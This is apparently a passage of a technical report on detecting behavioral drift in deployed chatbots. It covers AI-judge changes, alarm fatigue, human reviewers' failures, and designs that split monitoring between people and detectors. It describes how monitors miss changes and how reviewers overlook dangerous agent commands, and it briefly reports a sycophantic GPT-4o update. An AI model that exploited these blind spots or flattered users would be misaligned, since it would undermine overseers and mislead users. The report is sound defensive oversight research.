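Coherence and stability did not track the fall in accuracy. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 0.61 to 0.08, its stability rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.98, and its coherence, which started at 0.54, lost only 0.07. Consistency lost 0.15 from a starting value of 0.79, but most of that loss came after the model had already become inaccurate. A model that is wrong about the number of crates in a warehouse can still reason from that number without contradicting itself and give the same wrong answer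 every time. Pooling more conversations would not solve this problem, because it would make the coherence and stability scores more precise without making them track accuracy.

The models never changed in this experiment, so a weekly average of accuracy might look steady, but it would fall if users began to have longer conversations. A monitor could find the cause by comparing replies at the same point in test conversations with known answers.

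Şenol's pooling results are promising but rest on little data. CUSUM on groups of six conversations detected all three types of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma, with one false alarm in four unchanged groups. Four groups are too few to establish a false alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a monitor must run on 59 unchanged streams without an alarm.

### Replies that resemble each other

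Pooling replies helps only to the extent that they are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that adjusts for groups of related questions. A group whose answers always agree counts as one observation, while unrelated answers each count in full.

In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% could then take about 12,000 replies instead of 4,050. One well-known evaluation of misalignment has only eight questions. Sampling each a thousand times would give precise results for those questions but little information about any others.

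Live traffic has the same problem, because replies in the same conversation tend to be similar. Suppose the company in the running example takes its 200 daily replies from 20 conversations, ten from each, and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.2. The variance of the daily average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, times as large as for independent replies, so the 200 replies provide about as much information as 71 independent ones. The rule meant to give one false alarm a year would give one every few weeks.

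Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that the margin of error should also account for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Messing had three AI judges rate the safety of 141 replies from four chatbots. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating. In this case and one other, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Rating more replies doesn't reduce this part of the error. In another test, AI judges scored matches between pairs of chatbots, and Messing treated the average across three judges and five sets of instructions as the true figure. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one set of instructions contained that figure only 78% of the time, because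 they narrowed around the single judge's own average.

Kaplan found that the judge hardly mattered, but Kaplan and Messing measured different things. Kaplan used the same judge before and after a change, so the judge's general strictness cancelled out. Messing measured how far a rating would hold with other judges. A company that claims "5% of our replies are flattering" needs Messing's wider margin. If it claims only that flattery has increased, Kaplan's narrower margin is enough, as long as the judge has stayed the same.

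### When the judge changes

Kaplan argues that the judge can be less capable than the model it scores, because a constant judge's errors largely cancel. They cancel exactly only when the model has not changed, and they make a real change look smaller. Kaplan's judge recognized only 77% of known harmful medical answers, so the 42% it found with reasoning off may really have been about 55%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that carrying such a correction from one model to another assumes the judge makes the same errors on both. An update that changes a model's style could make that assumption false.

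Replacing the judge is riskier still. When Kaplan had a second judge rate some of the same replies in the earlier study, its ratings averaged 0.36 points lower, more than the 0.3 points Kaplan had chosen as the smallest difference worth caring about. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so shifting all its scores by the same amount could not correct the difference. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific comment on each.

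A provider can also replace a judge without notice. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the retailer Target uses OpenAI's o3 to score its product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. To catch changes in the judge, the system compares each run with the previous seven days and issues a warning if the average score drops by 1.5 points or the share of poor recommendations rises by 15 percentage points. A second check compares the last seven days with the last 30 and uses thresholds of one point and ten percentage points.

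These thresholds are wide. When the team changed o3's instructions, the share of substitute products that it correctly flagged as poor fell from 63% to 32%, but the share flagged across all products in the same test set fell by only about four points. A silent change with similar effects would probably go unnoticed, particularly because a judge that misses more faults makes the recommendations look better. Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgment and have not yet measured the false alarms or delays. Scores could also drop because either the judge or the recommendations changed, so they also advise rescoring a fixed set of items.

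*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns that advice into a detector. People label a set of items once, and the judge rescores one of them after every few ordinary replies. The items and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can move its scores on them. Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which shifted the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labeled items and one rescored after every five replies, the detector caught the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and one rescored after every 20 replies, it caught the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Repeating an ordinary significance test on the same scores gave false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

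Too few labeled items can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. Li made the judge much harsher, and because the main monitor relies on the same judge, it reported that the product had become worse. With only 50 labeled items, that alarm usually came first, and the procedure wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when users bring new kinds of cases. Fixed items miss this problem because the judge's scores on them stay the same, so only new human labels on recent replies would reveal it.

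### Planning the measurements

For the company that scores 200 replies a day, the easiest improvement is to take one reply from each of 200 conversations. By comparing a week of these replies with a four-week baseline, the company can detect a rise of about two percentage points from a rate of 5%. If it took ten replies from each of 20 conversations a day, the rise would have to be more than three points. Whenever the company reports that nothing has changed, it should state the smallest rise it could have detected and the reasoning setting it tested, so that someone else can check the claim. For example, it could report "no drift larger than two points with reasoning on."

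The company should also store the replies so that, when it has to replace the judge, it can run the old and new judges on the same material before switching. Zhang and Yang find that about 200 calls are enough to choose among three courses of action. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the company should not use it. If the new judge ranks items differently, the company has to rescore the old replies. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, a correction is enough.

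For rare behavior, having people check every flagged reply is a better safeguard than a fixed set of 200 items, because it would remove most of the false flags. A drop in a judge's specificity from 99% to 98.5% could look like a doubling in dangerous answers, but it changes only about one label in 200. Kaplan's judge changed about three in 200 when it labeled the same replies twice, so the fixed set would miss the drop. In the example with rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, accurate checking would cut the number of replies needed from 12,300 to about 4,500 for each version, and people would have to read only about 140 of them in total.

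## What happens when people review a detector's alarms

People can check a detector's alarms just as they can check an AI judge's flags. If the detector monitors everything and a person investigates each alarm, the pair should do better than either alone, because their strengths seem to complement each other. A detector does not tire, and its operator can set a threshold that allows for how rare real changes are, which people tend to neglect. A person at the company understands context and may know that a colleague edited the system prompt on Tuesday. That person can also read the conversations behind a suspicious number and tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

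Researchers have studied people paired with automated detectors since the 1960s, at first for cockpits and control rooms and lately for AI systems. Most of their results are less encouraging than the argument for pairing the two.

### The alarm and the reviewer as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed the detector and its human reviewer together using signal detection theory, which describes a detector by two quantities, sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence when something has happened and the average when nothing has, measured in standard deviations. For a day's count in the running example, d′ is a little under 2. The criterion is the level of evidence at which the detector raises the alarm, and changing it does not affect d′.

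In the model, the detector and the person each monitor a noisy channel, and the noise in the two channels is partly correlated. After an alarm, the person can examine the data and confirm or reject it. If the person looks only after alarms, the pair's hit rate is the detector's hit rate multiplied by the share of true alarms that the person confirms. The person can't find a shift that the detector missed, so they can improve on the detector only by rejecting false alarms.

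The correlation limits how much the person can contribute. An ideal observer who combines two equally sensitive channels multiplies d′ by √(2/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between their noise. The factor is 1.41 when the noise is independent, 1.15 when the correlation is 0.5, and 1 when the noise is identical, in which case the second channel adds nothing.

Designers usually choose the criterion that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods show that this is not the best setting for the alarm and the person reviewing it together. A lenient alarm can flag more cases than one person can check properly.

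An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A company tests 100 measures once a week and has five real shifts a year. At one setting, each measure gives one false alarm a year and the detector catches 90% of the shifts. If the noise follows a bell curve, these figures imply a d′ of about 3.35, which determines the share of shifts the detector catches at any other false-alarm rate. The reviewer has 100 hours a year, divides them equally among the alarms, and never mistakes a false alarm for a real shift. For each hour spent on a real shift, the reviewer has a 50% chance of recognizing it.

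| False alarms a year | Shifts the detector catches | Time for each alarm | Share of those that the reviewer recognizes | Shifts the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 6 minutes | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 90% | 57 minutes | 48% | 44% |
| 10 | 68% | 7.5 hours | 99% | 67% |
| 1 | 42% | 32 hours | 100% | 42% |

If a missed shift costs the company 280 times as much as a false alarm, a detector working alone should use the setting with 100 false alarms. If a reviewer with 100 hours has to check the alarms, the detector should use the stricter setting with 10. A reviewer with 1,000 hours could handle the 100 false alarms, and the pair would catch 90% of the shifts. Sorkin and Woods similarly conclude that designers can gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

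A reviewer and a detector together can also do worse than the detector alone. At these costs, the company would lose less by acting on every alarm at the second setting than by relying on a reviewer with 100 hours, who misses at least a third of the shifts at every setting. Acting on every alarm makes sense when the response is cheap and easy to reverse, such as returning to the previous version for a day.

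A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human work it will require. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### How many alarms are true

At the setting with 100 false alarms a year, the detector catches 90% of five shifts, or 4.5 on average. About 4.3% of its alarms are therefore true (4.5 of about 104). A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 96% of the time but would miss every shift.

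Catching all five shifts would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true, since only 5 of 105 would be. The share is low because real shifts are rare, so raising it means removing false alarms. A second test on fresh data can do this before a person reviews the alarms. Suppose the test passes 5% of false alarms and 90% of true ones. The reviewer then has about nine alarms to investigate in a year instead of 104, and about four of the nine are true.

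The second test needs fresh data because a false alarm occurs when a sample happens to contain too many bad replies, and the same replies would look just as suspicious if tested again. To detect the rise from 5% to 8%, a test this accurate needs about 1,150 replies from each version, which would take the company almost six days to sample unless it sends extra prompts. The second test also misses some real shifts. Together, the two tests catch 81% of the lasting ones, and a fault that ends after two days may be gone before the fresh data arrive.

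Other fields have the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that even a very accurate detector of computer intrusions will produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In one large security operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Stanton and Baber, in *Comparing Verbal Media for alarm Handling*, cite an estimate that as few as 1% of alarms in power generation and manufacturing were genuine, while the rest were false or only confirmed something.

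### Responses to mostly false alarms

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore the true ones. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. According to *Veritas-RPM* (2026), more than 70% of the alerts from patient monitors often require no action, and in some settings clinicians override more than 90% of the alerts from software that advises on treatment. Clinicians are right to override many of those alerts, so a high override rate does not prove that they are careless.

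*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people that separated sensible from harmful ignoring of alarms. Participants ordered supplies in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected about six containers a minute. In every condition, the system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The experimenters varied how common bad containers were so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the alarms were true.

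In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. When only 10% of the alarms were true, they eventually responded to about 16% of them, but when at least 70% were true, they responded to almost all. Ignoring the alarms was the most profitable strategy when most were false, because a miss and a needless response carried the same penalty.

The second experiment added a check that took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Participants now checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false, and made the right decision on 98% of them. But they had less time for the other task. Participants in the three groups with the fewest true alarms placed 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

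Making the check take about 14 seconds had little effect, but giving participants a third simultaneous task had a much larger one. When 10% of alarms were true, participants again ignored most alarms, even though they could still check them. When 30% were true, checking remained the most common response.

These results suggest that the second test is valuable. It raises the share of true alarms from 4%, lower than in any of the experiments, to 45%, a level at which people who could check an alarm usually did. But a drift reviewer rarely has a check that gives a certain answer in eight seconds. The pace is also different, since a company with 104 alarms a year gets only two a week. Its reviewer is more likely to neglect alarms because of other work than because they arrive too fast.

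Not everyone recommends fewer false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching for collisions. When the alerts gave four false alarms for every miss, instead of one, the pilots complied with them less but judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. A reviewer who trusts an alarm to catch nearly everything can pay attention to other work when it is silent. But even with the additional false alarms, 42 of 58 alerts in the simplest condition were true, because about half of the approaching aircraft were on a collision course, so the result does not support a setting at which 96% of alarms are false.

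### Rare errors in routine work

A reviewer who has seen nothing wrong for weeks may also stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code asked them to approve its commands as they worked, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

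In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Blocking only the commands that both flagged would have stopped 137, or 13%. Alarm review would probably stop more than that, because a person who has just received a warning is likely to look harder.

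Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose from a bad command. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked a safe one. Real users approve 97% of such requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. People evidently examine some of what they are asked to approve, although plans also give them more reasons to disagree.

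Errors are harder to catch when everything appears to work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed all the automatic checks but contained a defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, even though they had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

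A visible failure made participants more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven is a very small sample, and even participants who had not yet seen a failure fixed 39%, so part of the difference is probably chance. Showing participants their results after the first three tasks may have helped more, since the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could also explain some of that improvement.

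A dashboard without alarms shows only that the chosen measures have not crossed their thresholds, but a drift reviewer may take it as evidence that the whole system is behaving normally.

### Too much trust and too little

More reliable alarms can make reviewers less careful. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were true but on only 82% when 70% were true, because they accepted more alarms without checking them. Adding a second test to make drift alarms more reliable could have the same effect, especially if reviewers treat the second test as confirmation.

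Explanations do not reliably solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from an AI agent that browses the web. Participants used either the agent's usual record of its steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and linked each to the evidence.

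Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The display's marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement could have a green check mark when the agent had not met it. An explanation that software attaches to a drift alarm could also persuade a reviewer even if it were wrong. The sample was very small, but the results give no reason to expect that a clearer display alone would fix poor review.

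People can also give a detector's alarms too little weight. After a reliable alarm, a reviewer should need less evidence to conclude that something has changed. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people required less evidence after an alarm, but still more than they should have. A reviewer can therefore trust some alarms too much and others too little, depending on how reliable each is.

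### Averages across many experiments

These failures would matter less if people and machines together usually did better anyway. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

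On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, finds the same pattern in a much larger literature. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons and fell short of the better one by 0.35 across the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone.

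The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with:

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same setup for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

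In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how alarm review works. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few experiments, that gain could easily be due to chance. The idea that people and AI should each do the part they do better is therefore plausible but largely untested in this literature.

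Some of the evidence is more favorable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, although the larger update again found a loss. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors that cancelled out. Signal detection theory predicts this result for channels whose noise is only weakly correlated.

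### Evidence from outside the detector

Defenders of alarm review can reply that these averages come largely from tasks in which people and AI judged the same material, such as a hotel review or a photograph, whereas a drift reviewer may have evidence the detector never received. But a reviewer who only rereads the same chart has little to add, since a CUSUM with a sound baseline already weighs the counts on it better than people usually do.

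The release log, a record of what the company changed and when, can be strong evidence of whether an alarm is true. Of the nine alarms a year that pass the second test, about four are true and five false. Suppose 80% of real shifts begin within two days of a logged change, and 10% of the days in a year fall that close to one. On average, 3.2 true alarms and 0.5 false ones would then match a logged change, so an alarm with a match has an 87% chance of being true. An alarm without a match has about a 15% chance.

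The log is useful only if changes are rare enough. If 70% of days fell within two days of a change, an alarm that matched a change would have only a 48% chance of being true, hardly better than before the reviewer checked the log. The reviewer could still find a plausible cause for most of the false alarms. The log also omits changes that an outside provider makes without announcing them, and for a business customer those may be the most important kind.

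Software can also use the log. Shiryaev's rule, for example, could use a higher transition probability after each release. The person has a greater advantage with evidence that is hard to quantify, such as a colleague's account of an unusual workload or conversation transcripts like those in the Claude Code dispute.

Transcripts can also mislead a reviewer who expects to find a problem, because even a normal day's sample contains enough bad replies to seem to confirm it. The reviewer would learn more from a mix of old and new replies with the dates removed. If the bad replies from after the alarm look different from the earlier ones, that suggests a real change, but bad replies could also become more common without looking any different.

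The experiments therefore apply most directly when the reviewer is deciding whether a rate has changed. Detectors are probably better at this, and people worsened results most in experiments where the AI alone did better than people alone. The experiments apply less to deciding what caused a shift and whether it matters, where someone who knows the product should have an advantage. The size of that advantage is unknown, because none of the experiments described here gave reviewers release logs, days to investigate and colleagues to consult.

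Reviewers also need a chance to learn which alarms to trust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did better when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. In the example, a reviewer sees fewer than five true alarms a year and may never discover which shifts both the reviewer and the detector missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether people still catch them. A company could plant shifts of known size among the alarms to measure how many its reviewers miss and to give them practice with real changes in behavior.

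## Ways to divide the work between people and detectors

People add little when they second-guess a detector about whether a rate has changed. But they can diagnose causes, report problems that nobody is measuring, estimate how likely a change is, and hold back a release that seems wrong. The table lists four designs built around these jobs.

| Design | What people do | What software does | Failure it guards against | Tests on deployed language models |
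|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed alarms | Diagnose the cause | Raises alarms and checks them on fresh data | False alarms swamping reviewers | Parts only |
| Reports as data | Complain, correct or flag | Counts reports against a baseline | Ignoring what users have noticed | One, on past data |
| Human estimates | Choose behaviors, costs and probabilities | Updates the probability of a change | Over- and underreaction | Parts only |
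| Logged vetoes | Stop a release and state a probability | Measures whether they were right | Good metrics overriding a justified worry | None known |

The examples below apply each design to the company that scores 200 replies a day. The unwanted behavior is flattery, which rises from 5% of replies to 8%.

### Confirmed alarms

In this design, people see an alarm only after a second test has confirmed it:

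1. A CUSUM runs on the daily counts with a low threshold, which gives a false alarm about once a month and catches the rise in about two days on average.
2. After an alarm, software scores about 760 fresh replies from the next day's traffic and compares them with a four-week baseline of 5,600. This test passes 5% of false alarms and 90% of real changes.
3. If the test fails, the CUSUM returns to zero. If it passes, a person receives the replies, the estimated start date and the release log, and looks for the cause.

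A confirmed alarm takes a little over three days on average, and a false one reaches a person about once in 20 months. A CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms but no second test would take almost four days. The second test requires scoring about 9,000 replies a year on top of the usual 73,000. It saves more human time if the company monitors 20 behaviors, because people would have to investigate only 12 of the detectors' 240 false alarms a year.

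Both tests rely on the same AI judge, so a change in the judge could trigger both. The software should therefore check the judge by having it rescore a fixed set of labeled replies before it alerts anyone.

Nobody seems to have run this whole procedure on a deployed language model. Target uses a related system, in which o3 scores product recommendations. When a score is low, the model is given a second prompt to classify the failure, for example as a category mismatch or a data problem, and people review the result. Nesen and colleagues describe a trial in which experts judged 98 of 116 such alerts worth acting on, although only 65 met the stricter definition of a bad recommendation.

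We should expect a smaller share of a drift detector's alarms to be useful. Each of Target's alerts concerns a single recommendation, and experts rated 17.5% of the recommendations in a test set as bad, whereas real drift is rare. The second prompt also rechecks the same recommendation, so it can't remove false alarms caused by chance in the sample, as fresh data would.

Target chose instructions for o3 that produced fewer alerts, partly so that reviewers could keep up, even though the share of bad recommendations caught in a labeled test fell from 75% to 58%. Reviewers also found causes that were not evident from the scores alone. In one case, the alerts clustered among rarely viewed products in a few categories, and investigators traced them to a calculation error in one step of the recommendation software.

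Another way to use reviewers' time is to rank anomalies instead of raising alarms, as is done in disease surveillance. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, checks public health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. In its early work, described in *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, 2023), simple statistical models matched or beat more complex ones, including deep learning, at picking out points that experts considered important.

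Delphi had also tried alarms with thresholds. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, report that these produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers gave up on them and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. When a day had few interesting alerts, they also could not tell whether little had happened or the thresholds were wrong.

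The new system ranks up to five million data points a day by how far they depart from expectations. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month trial, they recorded events 54 times as fast as with the manual tool and about five times as fast as with a bare ranked list. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before.

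The 54-fold gain is in speed rather than accuracy, and much of it probably came from an interface that spared reviewers searching and scrolling. The trial did not measure how many real outbreaks the reviewers missed. Still, they kept using the system voluntarily, which they had not done with the alerts.

The company could likewise rank its 20 behaviors each morning by their CUSUM sums. But some behavior will always be at the top, even when nothing has changed, so a ranking alone has no false alarm rate. Delphi's data also arrive already counted, whereas the company has to pay to score every reply. And Delphi's reviewers can check a suspicious spike against outside reports of outbreaks, while the company has no outside record that shows whether its chatbot has changed.

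### Reports as data

A detector can treat complaints as another series of counts. This avoids relying on the impression someone forms from reading a few of them, which is a poor guide. Software or a person sorts each complaint into a fixed category, such as flattery, refusals or invented facts, and the company runs a detector on each category with its own baseline.

Suppose the chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day and one flattering reply in 500 leads to a complaint. The company gets 10 complaints about flattery a day before the rise and 16 after it. If complaints are independent, the evidence from one day's count is

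log L = 0.47 × complaints − 0.6 × expected complaints

where the expected number is what the baseline predicts. After the rise, this averages 1.52 a day, almost as much as the 1.62 from scoring 200 replies. With a threshold of 5.9, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about four days. Sorting the complaints costs little, but the method needs a lot of traffic. A business whose chatbot sends 1,000 replies a day would get one such complaint every ten days, and the delay would be more than a year.

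A growing user base can produce the same increase with no drift. If traffic grows to 160,000 replies a day, an unchanged chatbot will draw 16 complaints. The company should therefore make the expected number proportional to traffic, so that it also rises to 16. The day's evidence then changes from +1.5 to −2.1, which correctly counts against drift. Testers check more conversations before a launch, so the company should also count their flags per 100 conversations tested. If new users complain more readily than old ones, the two groups also need separate baselines.

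Publicity is harder to handle because it changes how willing people are to complain. If a news story makes users complain more about everything, the company can track flattery's share of all complaints. Suppose 10 of every 100 complaints are normally about flattery. A story that doubles both numbers leaves the share at 10%, while a real rise in flattery that adds 6 complaints brings it to 16 out of 106, or about 15%. Using shares increases the detection delay only from 3.9 days to 4.4.

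This correction fails if the story is about flattery itself, because the share will rise too. One check is to record when the conversation behind each complaint took place. If people are also complaining more about conversations from before the suspected change, publicity is the more likely cause. A better check is to score a random sample of replies, since a news story can't affect which replies the company samples. The story might still lead users to test the chatbot for flattery, so the company should also send the chatbot a fixed set of prompts. A surge in complaints would then trigger the same confirmation test as a CUSUM alarm.

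Changes in reporting can mislead in other ways. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a jump in hospitalizations caused by a new policy on recording them. A person who knows about the policy can discount the jump at once, while software might need days to adapt. Redesigning a chatbot's complaint button could likewise cause a jump in complaints even if the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

The medical scribe experiment at the University of California, San Francisco is the best test of human reports as data. Each observation was the difference between the scribe's draft and the note the doctor signed, so the detectors monitored the doctors' corrections. Every doctor has to finish the note, so these corrections don't come only from unhappy users, as complaints do.

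The edits also showed what had changed. Zhou and colleagues grouped the questions their method generated by theme. For questions about unneeded content, the average share of notes with a "yes" fell from 79% before the update to 60% after it. For questions about missing or corrected clinical information, it rose from 56% to 61%. These averages probably exaggerate the changes, because the method looks for questions on which the two periods differ. They still suggest that the update had mixed effects, which a count of edits alone might not have shown.

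Zhou and colleagues point out that fewer edits could mean better drafts or doctors who have stopped checking them. A hospital could distinguish the two by planting known errors in a few drafts under controlled conditions. The comparison with ordinary chatbots is also limited, because few users edit the replies they receive. Coding assistants are more comparable, because programmers often rewrite or delete the code they are given. The researchers replayed past notes around an update whose date they knew, so nobody has yet shown how such a monitor performs when a system attracts publicity or gains users.

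### Human estimates

In this design, people decide which behaviors to measure, how large a change matters, how harmful an undetected change would be, and how likely a change is on a given day. The detector uses these inputs in Shiryaev's rule to update the probability that a change has occurred, a task people do badly.

The company might find in its records that 3 of its last 15 releases changed the rate of flattery. It would then use a transition probability of 20% on the day of a release and perhaps 0.1% on other days. The table shows the probability of a change when each day's sample contains 16 flattering replies.

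| Days of data | Release, estimated at 20% | Release, estimated at 2% | No release, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 34% | 3% |
| 3 | 97% | 72% | 14% |

The probability at which to act depends on the costs. Suppose that switching to a backup model costs $1,000 a day and that a day of increased flattery does $4,000 of harm. A simple rule is to switch when the probability of a change exceeds 1,000/4,000, or 25%. After the release, the company would switch on the first day, but without a release it would wait until the fourth day, when the probability reaches 45%.

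The estimates don't have to be very accurate. The middle columns of the table differ by a factor of ten in the estimated chance of a change, but only about a day and a half of data makes up for that difference. Someone with a rough idea of how often releases cause trouble can therefore improve the detector considerably. Doing so mostly takes a few hours of discussion and a record of past releases.

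This division of labor targets system neglect. People state the transition probability once, before they see the data, and the formula gives it the right weight every time. They should not revise it after an alarming day, because that would count the day's evidence twice.

The main risk is that people will choose to measure only the behaviors they already worry about. Joshi and colleagues warn that alerts tuned to match reviewers' expectations often find only the kinds of anomaly reviewers already know. The company should therefore keep at least one broad test, such as log probability tracking, alongside its chosen measures.

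Zhou and colleagues tested a compromise on the scribe notes in which people use a prompt to describe the broad kinds of change they care about, such as clinical quality but not writing style, and the language model proposes specific questions. The hospital's staff found these questions useful. The test did not cover people's estimates of costs or transition probabilities. The mathematics for using such estimates is more than 60 years old, but applying them to deployed language models is still only a proposal.

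### Logged vetoes

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative signals if necessary. A logged veto would combine this power with the written predictions proposed earlier:

1. A tester may stop a release for up to five days, whatever the metrics show.
2. Before seeing any new measurements, the tester writes down the suspected behavior, the reason for suspecting it, and the probability that it has become worse by an agreed amount.
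3. The company scores about 1,050 replies from each version for that behavior, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%.
4. The company records the result and scores the tester's probability against it.

Testers also state the probability that behavior got worse in each release they let through. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the behavior got worse and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A tester who says 60% scores 0.16 if the behavior got worse and 0.36 if it did not.

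If one release in ten is faulty, someone who always forecasts a 10% chance of a fault will have an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A tester who objects to 80% of faulty releases and 5% of sound ones, and states the correct probabilities, will average about 0.05. If the tester instead objects to 40% of sound releases, the average will be about 0.085, hardly better than the constant forecast. It would take roughly 100 forecasts to show that the first tester beats the constant forecast, and roughly 300 to show that the second does. Forecasts about several behaviors in the same release would each provide less evidence, because they are not fully independent.

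A veto is a poor defense against the rise in flattery in the running example. A tester who reads 30 replies will see an average of 2.4 flattering ones instead of 1.5, a difference too small to notice reliably. Vetoes are more useful for changes in tone or manner that show up in a few conversations and that no metric covers. Each veto causes a delay of up to five days and requires scoring 2,100 replies, which is a small burden if the release would have reached millions of people.

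Sales forecasting shows what a company can learn by recording human interventions. Many companies let planners adjust software forecasts. Because the companies keep both versions, they can check each adjustment against actual sales. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analyzed more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies. At three of them, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

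The large adjustments probably helped because planners made them for specific reasons, such as a coming promotion, while many small ones were just tinkering. This supports requiring testers to give a reason before they stop a release and leaving small day-to-day movements to the detector.

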